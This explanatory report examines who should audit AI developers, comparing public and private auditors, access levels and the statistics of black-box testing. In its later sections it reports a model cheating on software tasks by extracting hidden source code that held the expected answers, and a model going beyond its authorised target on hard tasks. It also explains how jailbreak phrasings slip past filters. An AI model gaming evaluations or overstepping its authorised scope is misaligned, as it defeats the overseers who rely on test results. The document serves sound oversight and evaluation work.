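# Black-box, governance and security audits of AI developers: which ones a private market can provide under public oversight

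## What does an audit of an AI developer examine, and who can carry it out?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of the company that makes it, by someone outside the team being examined. The auditor judges the model or company against stated criteria. Developers, the companies that train and provide advanced AI models, keep much of their work confidential, partly for commercial reasons and partly because some details would help people misuse the models. Customers, insurers and governments therefore rely mostly on the developer's own account of how safe a model is and how well the company protects it. In accounting and consumer product testing, outside examiners see confidential material and publish conclusions that people without that access can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for similar examination of AI developers.

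Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, in an interview for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, called the term "AI audit" "so semantically charged" that listeners can hardly know what a speaker means by it. Some clients want a check on their management and others want a check for bias, and the two jobs have little in common.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might ask a model 300 questions about laboratory virology and report that it answered 62 per cent correctly. Deciding whether that score is too high for the model to be released to the public is a separate judgement.

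An auditor needs a criterion to judge the developer against. This can be the developer's safety framework, its written policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks. Suppose the developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that scores above 50 per cent on the virology test until it has added safeguards. The auditor checks whether the developer ran the test properly and what it did about the result, then concludes whether it kept its promise.

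A certifier issues a mark that buyers can trust without reading a report. For example, the UL mark on a toaster shows that it meets published safety standards. The mark is named after the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories and appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. AI has no mark of comparable standing. Accreditors check that certifiers are competent and follow the rules.

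The field uses "audit" more loosely than this. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) uses the term for exploratory evaluations and monitoring too, while Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that a benchmark alone is only a test, not yet an evaluation. A developer that says outsiders audited its model may therefore mean only that someone ran a set of questions on it.

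The criterion an audit applies is often its weak point. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes that without agreed standards an audit may become a weighing of many factors, and readers then need to know its scope and method. A compliance audit checks whether the developer does what its own framework or the law requires. An adequacy assessment examines whether the safeguards are good enough, which they may not be even if the developer follows all its own rules. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deployment. An auditor could confirm that claim without the public learning anything useful.

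### Governance, security and models

Stein and colleagues sort audits by what the auditor examines. In a governance audit, the auditor mostly reads documents to learn how the developer identifies and rates risks, what level of risk would lead it to act, who makes each decision and is accountable for it, and what the emergency plan is. She also checks whether the company's records confirm that it works this way. Some governance audits also cover training data, environmental reporting or labour in the supply chain.

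Security audits test how well a developer protects its models and data. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are the most valuable thing to protect because anyone who copies them has the model. A cybersecurity auditor may stage a break-in over the network, search for known vulnerabilities and rehearse the company's response to an attack. Security audits also cover physical security (doors, guards, data centres) and information security, which concerns who may read or copy what.

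A model audit examines the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects, and can take several forms. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks, often marked automatically. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. In adversarial tests, people or programs try to make the model produce something its developer did not intend, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Specialists in chemical or biological weapons sometimes take part. Methods for studying effects on people and society are the least settled. Researchers may compare how well volunteers do a task with and without the model, or follow how people use it over time, but for some areas of society nobody has yet worked out a method.

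A favourable result on one of these subjects can mislead readers about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe a developer that guards its public interface well but stores its weights carelessly. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the interface's protections, so a favourable report on the interface misses the larger danger. Auditors can also pass a flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues conclude that the lead auditor should examine the whole company. This complicates any plan to divide the work among different auditors, because someone still has to combine their findings.

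### What each kind of access shows

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the developer lets her see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the usual terms for levels of access from software testing. In a hypothetical example, a developer called Larkfield is about to release a chat assistant and claims that the assistant cannot give a beginner useful help with a dangerous pathogen. A filter between the user and the model blocks certain requests. Larkfield's engineers also use a stronger model that no customer has seen.

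A tester with black-box access sees only what goes into the assistant and what comes out. If she asks about pathogens in forty ways and the assistant refuses each time, she cannot tell whether the filter or the model stopped her, or whether the model has the knowledge at all, and another phrasing might work. She also doesn't know that the engineers' model exists. Her result is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because the evidence comes from the actual system and reflects how it would behave in practice, though this holds only for the prompts she tried. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

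Under grey-box access, Larkfield turns off the filter and shows her the model's written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that testers want this access because safeguards on a released product can hide what the model is capable of, and because the reasoning helps them distinguish a refusal from real inability. Without the filter, the model answers most of her questions, so she now knows that Larkfield's claim depends on the filter. She still cannot inspect the model's internals or trace an answer through them.

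A tester with white-box access can examine and modify those internals, including the weights. She can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer, search the model for knowledge that its answers don't reveal, and train it a little further to see whether dormant abilities appear. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. She cannot learn from the weights who at Larkfield approved the release, or whether a visitor could carry a disk out of the data centre.

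That requires evidence from outside the model. The auditor reads board minutes and release checklists, interviews staff, walks through the facilities, and reviews usage data and user complaints. Brundage and colleagues add signed statements by management and casual conversations with employees. At Larkfield, the auditor learns that the company ran its pathogen tests on an earlier version of the assistant and that the engineers have been using their stronger model for months. This evidence does not show how the assistant responds to a determined user. It may also give the auditor too favorable a view, since documents describe the intended design and not the system in operation. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes this limit in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

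Researchers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count further training of the model as a white-box technique, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* puts it under grey-box access. A description of what the auditor could do is therefore more useful to a reader of an audit report than the label. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

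Some audits need only black-box access to the model, or none at all. Stein and colleagues estimated the access each task requires, drawing on replies from eleven specialists at developers, regulators, universities and non-profits. They estimated that governance and cybersecurity audits need no access to the model itself and that benchmarks need black-box access. Their estimate for expert adversarial testing was black-box or grey-box access, with a question mark. Only tests for capabilities such as deception or a model's ability to copy itself needed white-box access.

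### Developing, collecting, judging

An audit also has steps, which Stein and colleagues describe for a benchmark audit. The auditor first develops the method by choosing or building the tests, which takes knowledge of the model, testing and the danger in question. Then she collects evidence by running the model through the tests, often after a lot of engineering to make the software work together. Finally, she judges the results, decides whether the company must run more tests or correct something, and writes the report.

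Several bodies can share this work. In Larkfield's case, a government institute could write the pathogen questions and keep them secret so that Larkfield cannot train its model on them. A private firm could put the questions to the model, and a regulator could decide whether the score is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar division that already exists in European Union product safety. Manufacturers test their goods against common standards and keep the technical file. For high-risk products, an accredited outside assessor called a "notified body" reviews the design and runs its own tests. Public authorities spot-check products on sale.

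Outsiders often carry out only one step of an AI developer's safety assessment. The Frontier Model Forum describes replication, in which an outsider reruns the developer's tests, and methodology review, in which an outsider judges whether the tests measure the right thing. A methodology reviewer might object that questions about pathogens measure general microbiology and reveal little about the ability to build a weapon. She would not notice a mistake in how the company ran the test, because she does not run it herself. In a holistic review, the outsider follows the developer's reasoning from the results to the claim that the model is safe. A developer can truthfully report any of these as outside assessment, so it matters which step the outsider carried out and who did the rest.

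Someone may also have to check the auditors. Stein and colleagues treat that as an audit in its own right, with similar steps.

### Four kinds of auditor

Stein and colleagues distinguish four kinds of auditor and give each a typical profile, drawn from research on auditing in other fields.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | High: the company neither chooses nor pays it | Slow to expand | Builds up where the public cares about the risk; niche skills may be missing | Can insist on evidence and hold secret material |
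| Publicly appointed auditor | High in principle: good work wins the next appointment | Tendering causes delay | Specialist | Weaker than a public body's; may need security clearance |
| Auditor chosen by the audited company | At risk: leniency may win repeat business | Grow quickly with demand | Specialist | Weaker than a public body's; may need security clearance |
| Internal auditor | Low: shares the company's interests | Directly available, but vary with the company's size | Knows the product best; weaker on effects outside the company | Usually the best, unless colleagues block it |

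Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have already tested AI models before release. A public authority can also appoint outside auditors, which can be firms, universities or charities. Auditors chosen by the company are closest to much current practice, in which outsiders depend on a developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field. Internal auditors work for the developer but outside the team they examine, and they gain some independence if they report to the board rather than to management.

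These profiles are idealised, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Government inspectors may hope for a job at the company they inspect, and politicians may pressure them. A publicly appointed auditor may also sell consultancy to the company it audits. Internal auditors are more useful than their low independence suggests. NTIA found in 2024 that internal evaluation was more mature than independent evaluation, and warned that pressure to open it to outsiders could make companies examine themselves less rigorously. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, partly because people tend to judge their own work leniently.

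None of the four does well in every column, but the entries can change if, for example, an agency hires specialists or a legislature gives private auditors a right to see documents. Stein and colleagues proposed a division of the work in 2024, after comparing how nine high-risk industries arrange their audits. Which combinations of audit type and step private firms can take on, and under what public control, has since become a practical question, because six companies have agreed in a voluntary accord to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord was signed in September, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

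## How can one decide which audits need a public auditor?

One way to decide is to see when governments audit risky products in other industries themselves and when they leave the work to private firms. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, derived a three-step rule from their differences, and applied the rule to AI.

Eight of the nine regimes are American. Five cover the airworthiness of civil aircraft, the approval of medical software, the authorisation of radio-frequency devices, the annual reports of listed companies and the rating of financial securities. The other three cover cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, at defence contractors and in the power grid. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms. Stein and colleagues looked for cases in critical infrastructure sectors with many new patents, since AI may carry comparable risks and changes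 quickly.

The regimes differ in who collects the evidence and who judges it. At nuclear plants, the regulator and the plant's own staff collect the evidence on cybersecurity, and the regulator judges it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. Similarly, private firms do most of the work of auditing company accounts.

### Seven conditions

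To explain the difference, Stein and colleagues rated each regime low, medium or high on seven conditions. They used a measurable proxy for each condition, because conditions such as uncertainty are hard to measure directly. The table gives the proxies and the ratings for two of the regimes.

| Condition | Proxy | Nuclear cybersecurity | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk uncertainty | Length of the relevant international (ISO) standards, and the share still in development | Medium | Low |
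| Harm to outsiders | Likelihood and impact in the UK's National Risk Register | High | Low |
| Public salience (how much the public cares about the risk) | Google News results over five years | High | Medium |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | High | Low |
| Verification cost | How invasive the test procedure is | Medium | Medium |
| Information sensitivity | Strictest government secrecy rule that applies | High | Medium |
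| Skill specificity | Salary for comparable private work | Medium | Low |

Verification cost is low if the auditor can rely on simulations or on reasoning from outside, and high if she has to test the product where people use it, as with aircraft. The Herfindahl index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' market shares. For AI, Stein and colleagues assume two firms with 25 per cent of the market each and four with 12.5 per cent each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875. They count anything above 1,000 as high.

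The paper then scores low ratings as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and averages them. Company accounts have three medium and four low ratings, so their average is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 7 = 1.43. Nuclear cybersecurity has four high and three medium ratings, so its average is (4 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 7 = 2.57. The paper's appendix gives 2.66 because it leaves out one of the seven ratings.

### The three steps

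Four of the conditions make up what Stein and colleagues call criticality: harm to outsiders, risk uncertainty, verification cost and information sensitivity. They argue that when these are high, the quality of an audit matters more than its cost or speed, and that quality depends on an independent auditor with enough skill and access. The other three conditions affect whether a public body could handle the work. A concentrated market has few firms to audit, so an agency that grows slowly can keep up. Public concern about a risk helps the agency get money and staff. The agency may struggle to hire if the work takes rare skills.

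The first step is to decide whether an audit is critical. If it is, a public body or a publicly appointed auditor should carry it out. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standardised.

If the audit is not critical, the second step is to find out who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Private firms have the advantage where there are many audits and the auditor needs no sensitive information. For example, radio devices are so numerous and varied that a public body could not examine every one. The third step is to match these needs with the strengths of the four kinds of auditor.

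Larkfield is the imaginary developer whose chat assistant refuses questions about pathogens. A private firm can check whether its managers signed the release checklist, because the auditor uses methods familiar from other industries and learns nothing that would help an attacker. Another audit requires an expert to turn off the filter and try to get instructions for a pathogen out of the model. She has no standard method, her results would be dangerous if they leaked, and a mistake could lead to many deaths. Under the rule, a public body or someone it appoints should do this work.

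### Where AI falls on the scale

The scores do not determine which audits need a public auditor across the AI industry as a whole. The next table lists the nine regimes in Stein and colleagues' order, by how much of the audit the public body does. The averages are calculated from the ratings in their appendix.

| Regime | Public body's involvement (1 = highest) | Average of all seven conditions | Average of the four criticality conditions |
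|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 1 | 2.57 | 2.50 |
| Aircraft | 2 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| Medical software | 3 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| Online platforms | 4 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 5 | 1.86 | 1.75 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 6 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Radio devices | 7 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| Company accounts | 8 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| Securities ratings | 9 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| Advanced AI | – | 1.71 to 2.86 | 1.50 to 3.00 |

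AI's score is a range because Stein and colleagues were unsure about six of its seven ratings. If every doubtful rating takes its lower value, AI has five medium and two low ratings, which average (5 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 7 = 1.71. That is below the power grid, where the public body helps to develop the standards and others do most of the rest. If every doubtful rating takes its higher value, AI has six high ratings and one medium, which average (6 × 3 + 1 × 2) / 7 = 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. On criticality alone, AI could therefore be anywhere from level with company accounts to the top of the scale.

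Two people can therefore apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. Someone who expects little harm from AI can leave nearly all of the auditing to private firms, while someone who expects catastrophes can ask for a regime like the nuclear one. Half the gap between the two totals comes from harm to outsiders and information sensitivity, each of which could be rated low or high. The low ratings reflect conditions in 2024, when the UK's risk register had no entry for advanced AI and few rules restricted what a developer could share about a model.

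The lowest rating for harm has since become harder to defend. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites recent breaches in which AI agents hacked into government data and leaked information about users. These incidents were far less harmful than a nuclear accident, so the highest rating is still a forecast.

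For this reason, Stein and colleagues offer their advice only "if policymakers agree" with their account of the risks. They also look at each type of audit separately instead of continuing to treat AI as one case.

### The recommended division

| Audit | Access | Expertise | Verification cost | Information sensitivity | Recommended auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Documents and staff; none to the model | Compliance auditors | Partly manual review of documents | Low: a leak would not harm the public | Private market under public oversight |
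| Security | Facilities and systems; none to the model | Security professionals | Inspections, partly manual | High for some audits | Private market under public oversight, with an exception for the most sensitive |
| Benchmarks | Black-box | Machine-learning engineers | Low: mostly automated | Low | Private market under public oversight |
| Adversarial tests with inside access | Grey-box or white-box | Machine-learning engineers and specialists in the danger | High: manual, no standard method | High: results may show how to misuse the model | Public body or publicly appointed auditor |
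| Effects on people and society | Black-box, or data on how people use the model | Social scientists | High: manual, no standard method | Depends on the usage data | Mixed, with a public body taking part |

Public oversight here means that a public authority accredits auditors, sets quality standards and imposes consequences on auditors who fall short. Stein and colleagues suggest that a joint team of government officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer run the critical tests. They think this is feasible because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, though they roughly estimate that a country like the United States would still need hundreds of public employees. Brundage and colleagues would instead give private auditors deep access to secret material.

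Stein and colleagues took the access levels in this table largely from Casper and colleagues and the expertise entries from practitioners, rather than deriving them from the seven proxies. They call the result an "assumed status quo". A reader could therefore accept this table but reject the scoring of the nine industries, or the reverse. For example, the case for private governance audits depends on the claim that the methods are mature elsewhere and that a leak would do little damage, which a reader can check without data on nuclear security analysts' pay.

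The division between public and private auditors is least clear for black-box tests. In their abstract, Stein and colleagues assign black-box model evaluations in general to the private market, but in the body of the paper they include only "certain kinds", with benchmarks as the example. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of proposals for a treaty, follows the narrower version. It assigns benchmarks to private auditors and leaves tests for critical risks to public auditors with security clearances.

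The two versions differ over a case like Larkfield's, in which a biologist tries to get dangerous instructions from the released assistant by clever prompting. Stein and colleagues list three features of audits that need a public body: a critical risk, grey-box or white-box access, and sensitive information. The biologist's test has the first and third, since the risk is critical and a successful prompt is itself sensitive, but her access is only black-box. Stein and colleagues' first step would still make the test a public task, because criticality does not depend on the level of access.

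A heading in the paper adds to the confusion. The recommendation for direct public involvement is headed "Gray- and Black-Box Model Evaluations for Critical Risks", but the text below it concerns "white- or gray-box access". The abstract agrees with the text, so the heading is almost certainly a mistake. Anyone who reads only the headings would conclude that governments should run the black-box tests and might leave the white-box tests to the market.

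### How much nine cases can show

The comparison describes who audits, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the audits work and cannot show that the conditions caused the arrangements. To get from existing practice to a recommendation, they borrow an assumption from the economist Claude Ménard's work on hybrid organisations that governance is effective mainly when the body in charge suits the conditions it faces. The recommendation also depends on today's regimes suiting their conditions. If they don't, AI policymakers who copy them will repeat their faults.

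There are reasons to doubt that the comparison shows which audits need a public auditor. Company accounts have one of the lowest scores, which suggests that private auditors can safely handle them, yet Stein and colleagues mention that auditors withheld information in the Enron scandal. Congress tightened the rules afterwards, so the scandal is not evidence against the present regime, but it does show that private auditing can fail badly in an industry with low criticality. Stein and colleagues also note that politics and the skills that particular government departments happened to have can decide who audits an industry, so a regulator may run an audit today because it was once the only body with the skills to do it.

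The numbers are also fragile. The averages give every condition the same weight and treat the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high. Stein and colleagues based the cut-offs partly on the distribution of the nine cases and call them "somewhat arbitrary". The match between scores and public involvement would be more convincing if it held for industries that weren't used to set the cut-offs.

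The number of news results for a search can be a poor proxy for public concern. A search for "cyber security nuclear plant" returned 43 million news results, while "cybersecurity power grid" returned about 50,000. The public is unlikely to care 860 times as much about cybersecurity at nuclear plants as in the power grid, so the wording of the searches probably explains most of the gap.

Other ratings do not follow the paper's own rules. Medical software and online platforms have the same values in the risk register, a limited impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent, but the appendix rates the harm as high for medical software and low for platforms. Under the published cut-offs, both should be low. Correcting this lowers medical software's criticality score to 1.75, the same as radio devices, although the regulator takes part in every step of medical software audits and leaves radio device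 audits mostly to private firms. The text and appendix also disagree on the sensitivity of information about radio devices, which is lower in the text and high in the appendix, and on public concern about AI, which is high in the text and medium in the appendix.

Stein and colleagues' five ratings of criticality and market concentration distinguish only the extremes. Nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft average 2.6, while radio devices, company accounts and securities ratings average between 1.4 and 1.6. Public bodies do far more of the work in the first group than in the second. The four regimes in between all average 2.0, but the public body's role in them ranges from carrying out every step of the audit to only developing standards. The scores therefore don't help in choosing among those arrangements, and much of the plausible range for AI is in this middle group.

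The three-step rule is therefore more useful as a list of reasons than as a measurement. An independent auditor makes sense when mistakes would hurt people outside the company or when the evidence is too dangerous to share widely. That reasoning doesn't depend on the averages, though the cases support it less than a reader might infer from averages given to decimal places.

### Whether AI audits are standard enough

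The rule's strictest condition is that a company may choose its auditor only where the testing procedure is standardised. Much of AI auditing does not yet meet this condition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits of AI systems built from several components and finds more than 28 approaches, aimed at 33 different qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be, and about two thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals. In American aircraft certification, by contrast, outside auditors must complete a specified training course.

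That review covers one branch of the field, and governance auditors can borrow the established methods that other industries use to examine risk management. Testers also run benchmarks in a fairly uniform way. Security audits are a less certain case, because Stein and colleagues call them relatively standardised in one passage and unstandardised in another. If the condition is taken literally, a developer should not choose its own auditor for any unstandardised audit, even one that needs only black-box access. A public authority could still appoint a private firm to do it.

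Standards may also be harder to set for AI than they were for older industries. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical research and aviation as examples of mature oversight but calls the analogies imperfect. AI capabilities change fast enough to make an audit before release "a moving target", and people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the outcome of a drug trial or the airworthiness of a plane.

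The case studies suggest how standards might develop. In fields such as aviation, the life sciences and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over some of the work. This suggests that a task that needs a public auditor now may suit a private one later, once auditing it is better understood. Stein and colleagues expect public bodies to be heavily involved in AI at least in the medium term. They also warn that private firms may keep what they learn to themselves, so an authority that hands over an audit too early could lose its chance to learn how to supervise it.

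### Later versions and other rules

In August 2025 Stein and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper under a new title, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* AISIs are AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The new abstract mostly uses "evaluate" where the 2024 conference abstract used "audit" throughout, but the recommended division is the same. The new wording suits the institutes, which mainly run tests, but the evidence still comes from regimes in which somebody judges a company or product against rules. It therefore supports conclusions about who should make that judgement better than conclusions about who should run exploratory tests.

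Some of the same researchers adapted the framework to another task, designing the tests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, first ask who is capable of developing a given test, considering skills, secrecy, access and cost, and then which of the capable candidates is quick and independent enough. They work through three examples:

- For a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, with near-complete access to its internals, they choose government bodies. The work may need classified information.
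- For studies of whether a model helps people to make biological weapons from unclassified information, they would have public bodies fund several outside groups, and possibly require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.
- For black-box tests of misuse in cyberattacks they recommend the same arrangement as for the unclassified biological studies.

The cyber example departs from the three-step rule. Thurnherr and colleagues rate the possible harm as large, the uncertainty as high and the standardisation as low, all of which favour a public auditor under that rule. They still choose outside groups, because much of the information is unclassified and plenty of experts work outside government. A public body can also inspect a finished test before using it, so a badly designed test does less harm than a biased verdict. Public money keeps the outside group from depending on the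 company whose model it will test. For black-box work on serious risks, publicly funded outside groups are a middle course between a government laboratory and a contractor the developer picks.

Kalkar and colleagues instead ask whether a specific use of an AI tool needs evaluation, and if so, whether an independent body must do it or the developer's own tests and existing regulators are enough. The answer depends on where and how people use the model. If an employer uses one model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. The criteria include how severe and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether someone can contest the decision. Lawmakers would set these criteria so that evaluators do not decide which risks deserve regulation.

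Stein and colleagues exclude audits of products built on a model, so their rule would not cover the employer's screening tool. The approach of Kalkar and colleagues does cover the tool and can show that it needs an independent evaluator, but not whether that evaluator should be a public body or a private firm. A model whose weights a thief could copy is also dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use, and auditors should assess that danger by examining the developer's security and the model itself.

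## What can a private evaluator learn from black-box tests?

A black-box test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one, because a different question might have brought the ability out. This matters for the division of work that Stein and colleagues propose, which leaves at least some black-box tests to private firms.

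### From a risk to a score

An evaluator with only a customer's access to Larkfield's chat assistant works in six steps. In the table, an API is a connection that lets her software send the model questions automatically.

| Step | Access she needs | Skills | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | None | Specialist in the danger | None |
| Write or select tasks | An open model to try them on | Specialist and test designer | Little |
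| Query the model | An account and an API | Software engineer | Larkfield's servers run the model and she pays for each query |
| Grade the answers | The answers | Specialist, or software where answers are fixed | Little, unless a second model does the marking |
| Estimate the uncertainty | All results, including failed runs | Statistician | Little |
| Report | The model's exact version and settings | All of the above | None |

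The first two steps determine what the score will mean. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find hidden text in a practice computer system. These may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to carry out a real attack. The test also has to be suitably difficult, because one that every model passes gives no warning, and a very hard one can miss a dangerous ability that a model already has.

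Good tasks are expensive to make. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) needed 14 specialised partners to make the 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which cover fields from chip design to biology. An evaluator can at least develop her tasks without Larkfield's help. Stein and colleagues advise evaluators to build tests on open models, which anyone can download, and then use them on closed ones.

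A model's score on a black-box test depends on the software around it, including which tools the model may use and how the software returns results to it. Small changes in a prompt can also alter the score, as can the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators often discover such effects only when a second team repeats a test.

How an evaluator grades cheating can change the result even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before its release. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours when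 it counted them as successes. When METR discarded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far more capable than its rivals. METR also had more access than an ordinary customer, since OpenAI gave it a version without safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. A tester who saw only the finished answers would have found it harder to notice the cheating.

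### Why private firms could compete for this work

Stein and colleagues would leave benchmarks to a market because benchmarks are fairly standardised, quick to run and unlikely to reveal anything harmful. They also think competition could produce better tests and more people who know how to run them.

Outsiders can check each other's results cheaply, at least once a model is on sale. For example, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside study, estimates how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete half the time without writing out its reasoning, and gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics tasks alone. The agreement is encouraging, although the range is wide and the model solved nearly all the tasks.

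A tester of a public model is also freer to publish. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR could freely publish the parts that relied only on information that has since become public.

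The market is still small. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements of public models, that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests of dangerous capabilities have no technical standards, so different firms' results are hard to compare. Customers cannot easily tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one, which is a particular problem if the evaluator depends on developers for income.

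### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the evaluator sends Larkfield's assistant 3,000 requests and gets no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1 per cent.

Suppose an evaluator runs about 3,000 trials of an assistant and finds no harmful answers. If the failure rate were above 0.1 per cent, she would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of that result. But if people use the assistant ten million times a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 harmful answers daily. Her result is also consistent with no harmful answers at all. To show at the same confidence that the assistant gives at most one harmful answer a day, she would need about 30 million trials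 without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. If she sent each of 30 prompts 100 times, and the assistant reacts to a given prompt in the same way every time, she effectively has only 30 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5 per cent, or 950,000 harmful answers a day. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends calculating the uncertainty from groups of related trials, not individual ones.

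OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched, reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 per cent of trials, against 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. That is a large improvement on any reasonable number of trials, but how close to zero we can infer the true rate to be depends on that number. After 50 clean trials, the true rate could still be almost 6 per cent.

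Ordinary scores also need confidence intervals. If a model answers 62 per cent of 300 virology questions correctly, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 56.5 to 67.5 per cent, so the model is clearly above a limit of 50 per cent. A score of 53 per cent would not show whether the model is above that limit. Intervals tend to be wider for long tasks, because there are fewer such tasks. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

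### Attackers do not send typical requests

The bound of 0.1 per cent applies only to requests like those in the test. An evaluator can approximate ordinary use by sampling the kinds of questions customers ask. But attackers look for an unusual request that works, and once they find one they can repeat it and share it.

Suppose one ordinary request in 100 million contains a phrasing that gets past Larkfield's filter. The evaluator's 3,000 trials have a 0.003 per cent chance of including it. But if an attacker learns the phrasing from an online forum, the filter fails on 100 per cent of his requests, a rate that no sample of ordinary use would have predicted.

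Persistence also helps an attacker. If a request works on average once in 1,000 attempts, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. An evaluator who sees no successes in 3,000 trials therefore cannot rule out a weakness that an attacker would almost certainly exploit with the same number of attempts.

The evaluator can imitate attackers by hiring people to try to break the safeguards, or by using software to search for weak points. This gives a better idea of what an attack would take. But her result depends on her team's skill and time, and there is no population of attacks that she could sample at random. A finding such as "our specialists failed in 200 hours" is therefore useful, but it doesn't give a statistical upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds.

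### The case against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues set out the general objection to black-box tests in 2024, when outside audits of the leading models consisted mostly of them. Testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model can receive, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. Without further assumptions, results on the tested inputs guarantee nothing about the others. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

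Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users' opinions. A black-box tester can tell the model in some conversations that she is conservative and in others that she is liberal, and compare the answers. If the answers don't differ, she has found no sycophancy in those conversations. With inside access, she could check whether the model's internal state distinguishes between the two kinds of user. If it doesn't, the model has no basis for treating them differently, which is stronger evidence against sycophancy than matching answers.

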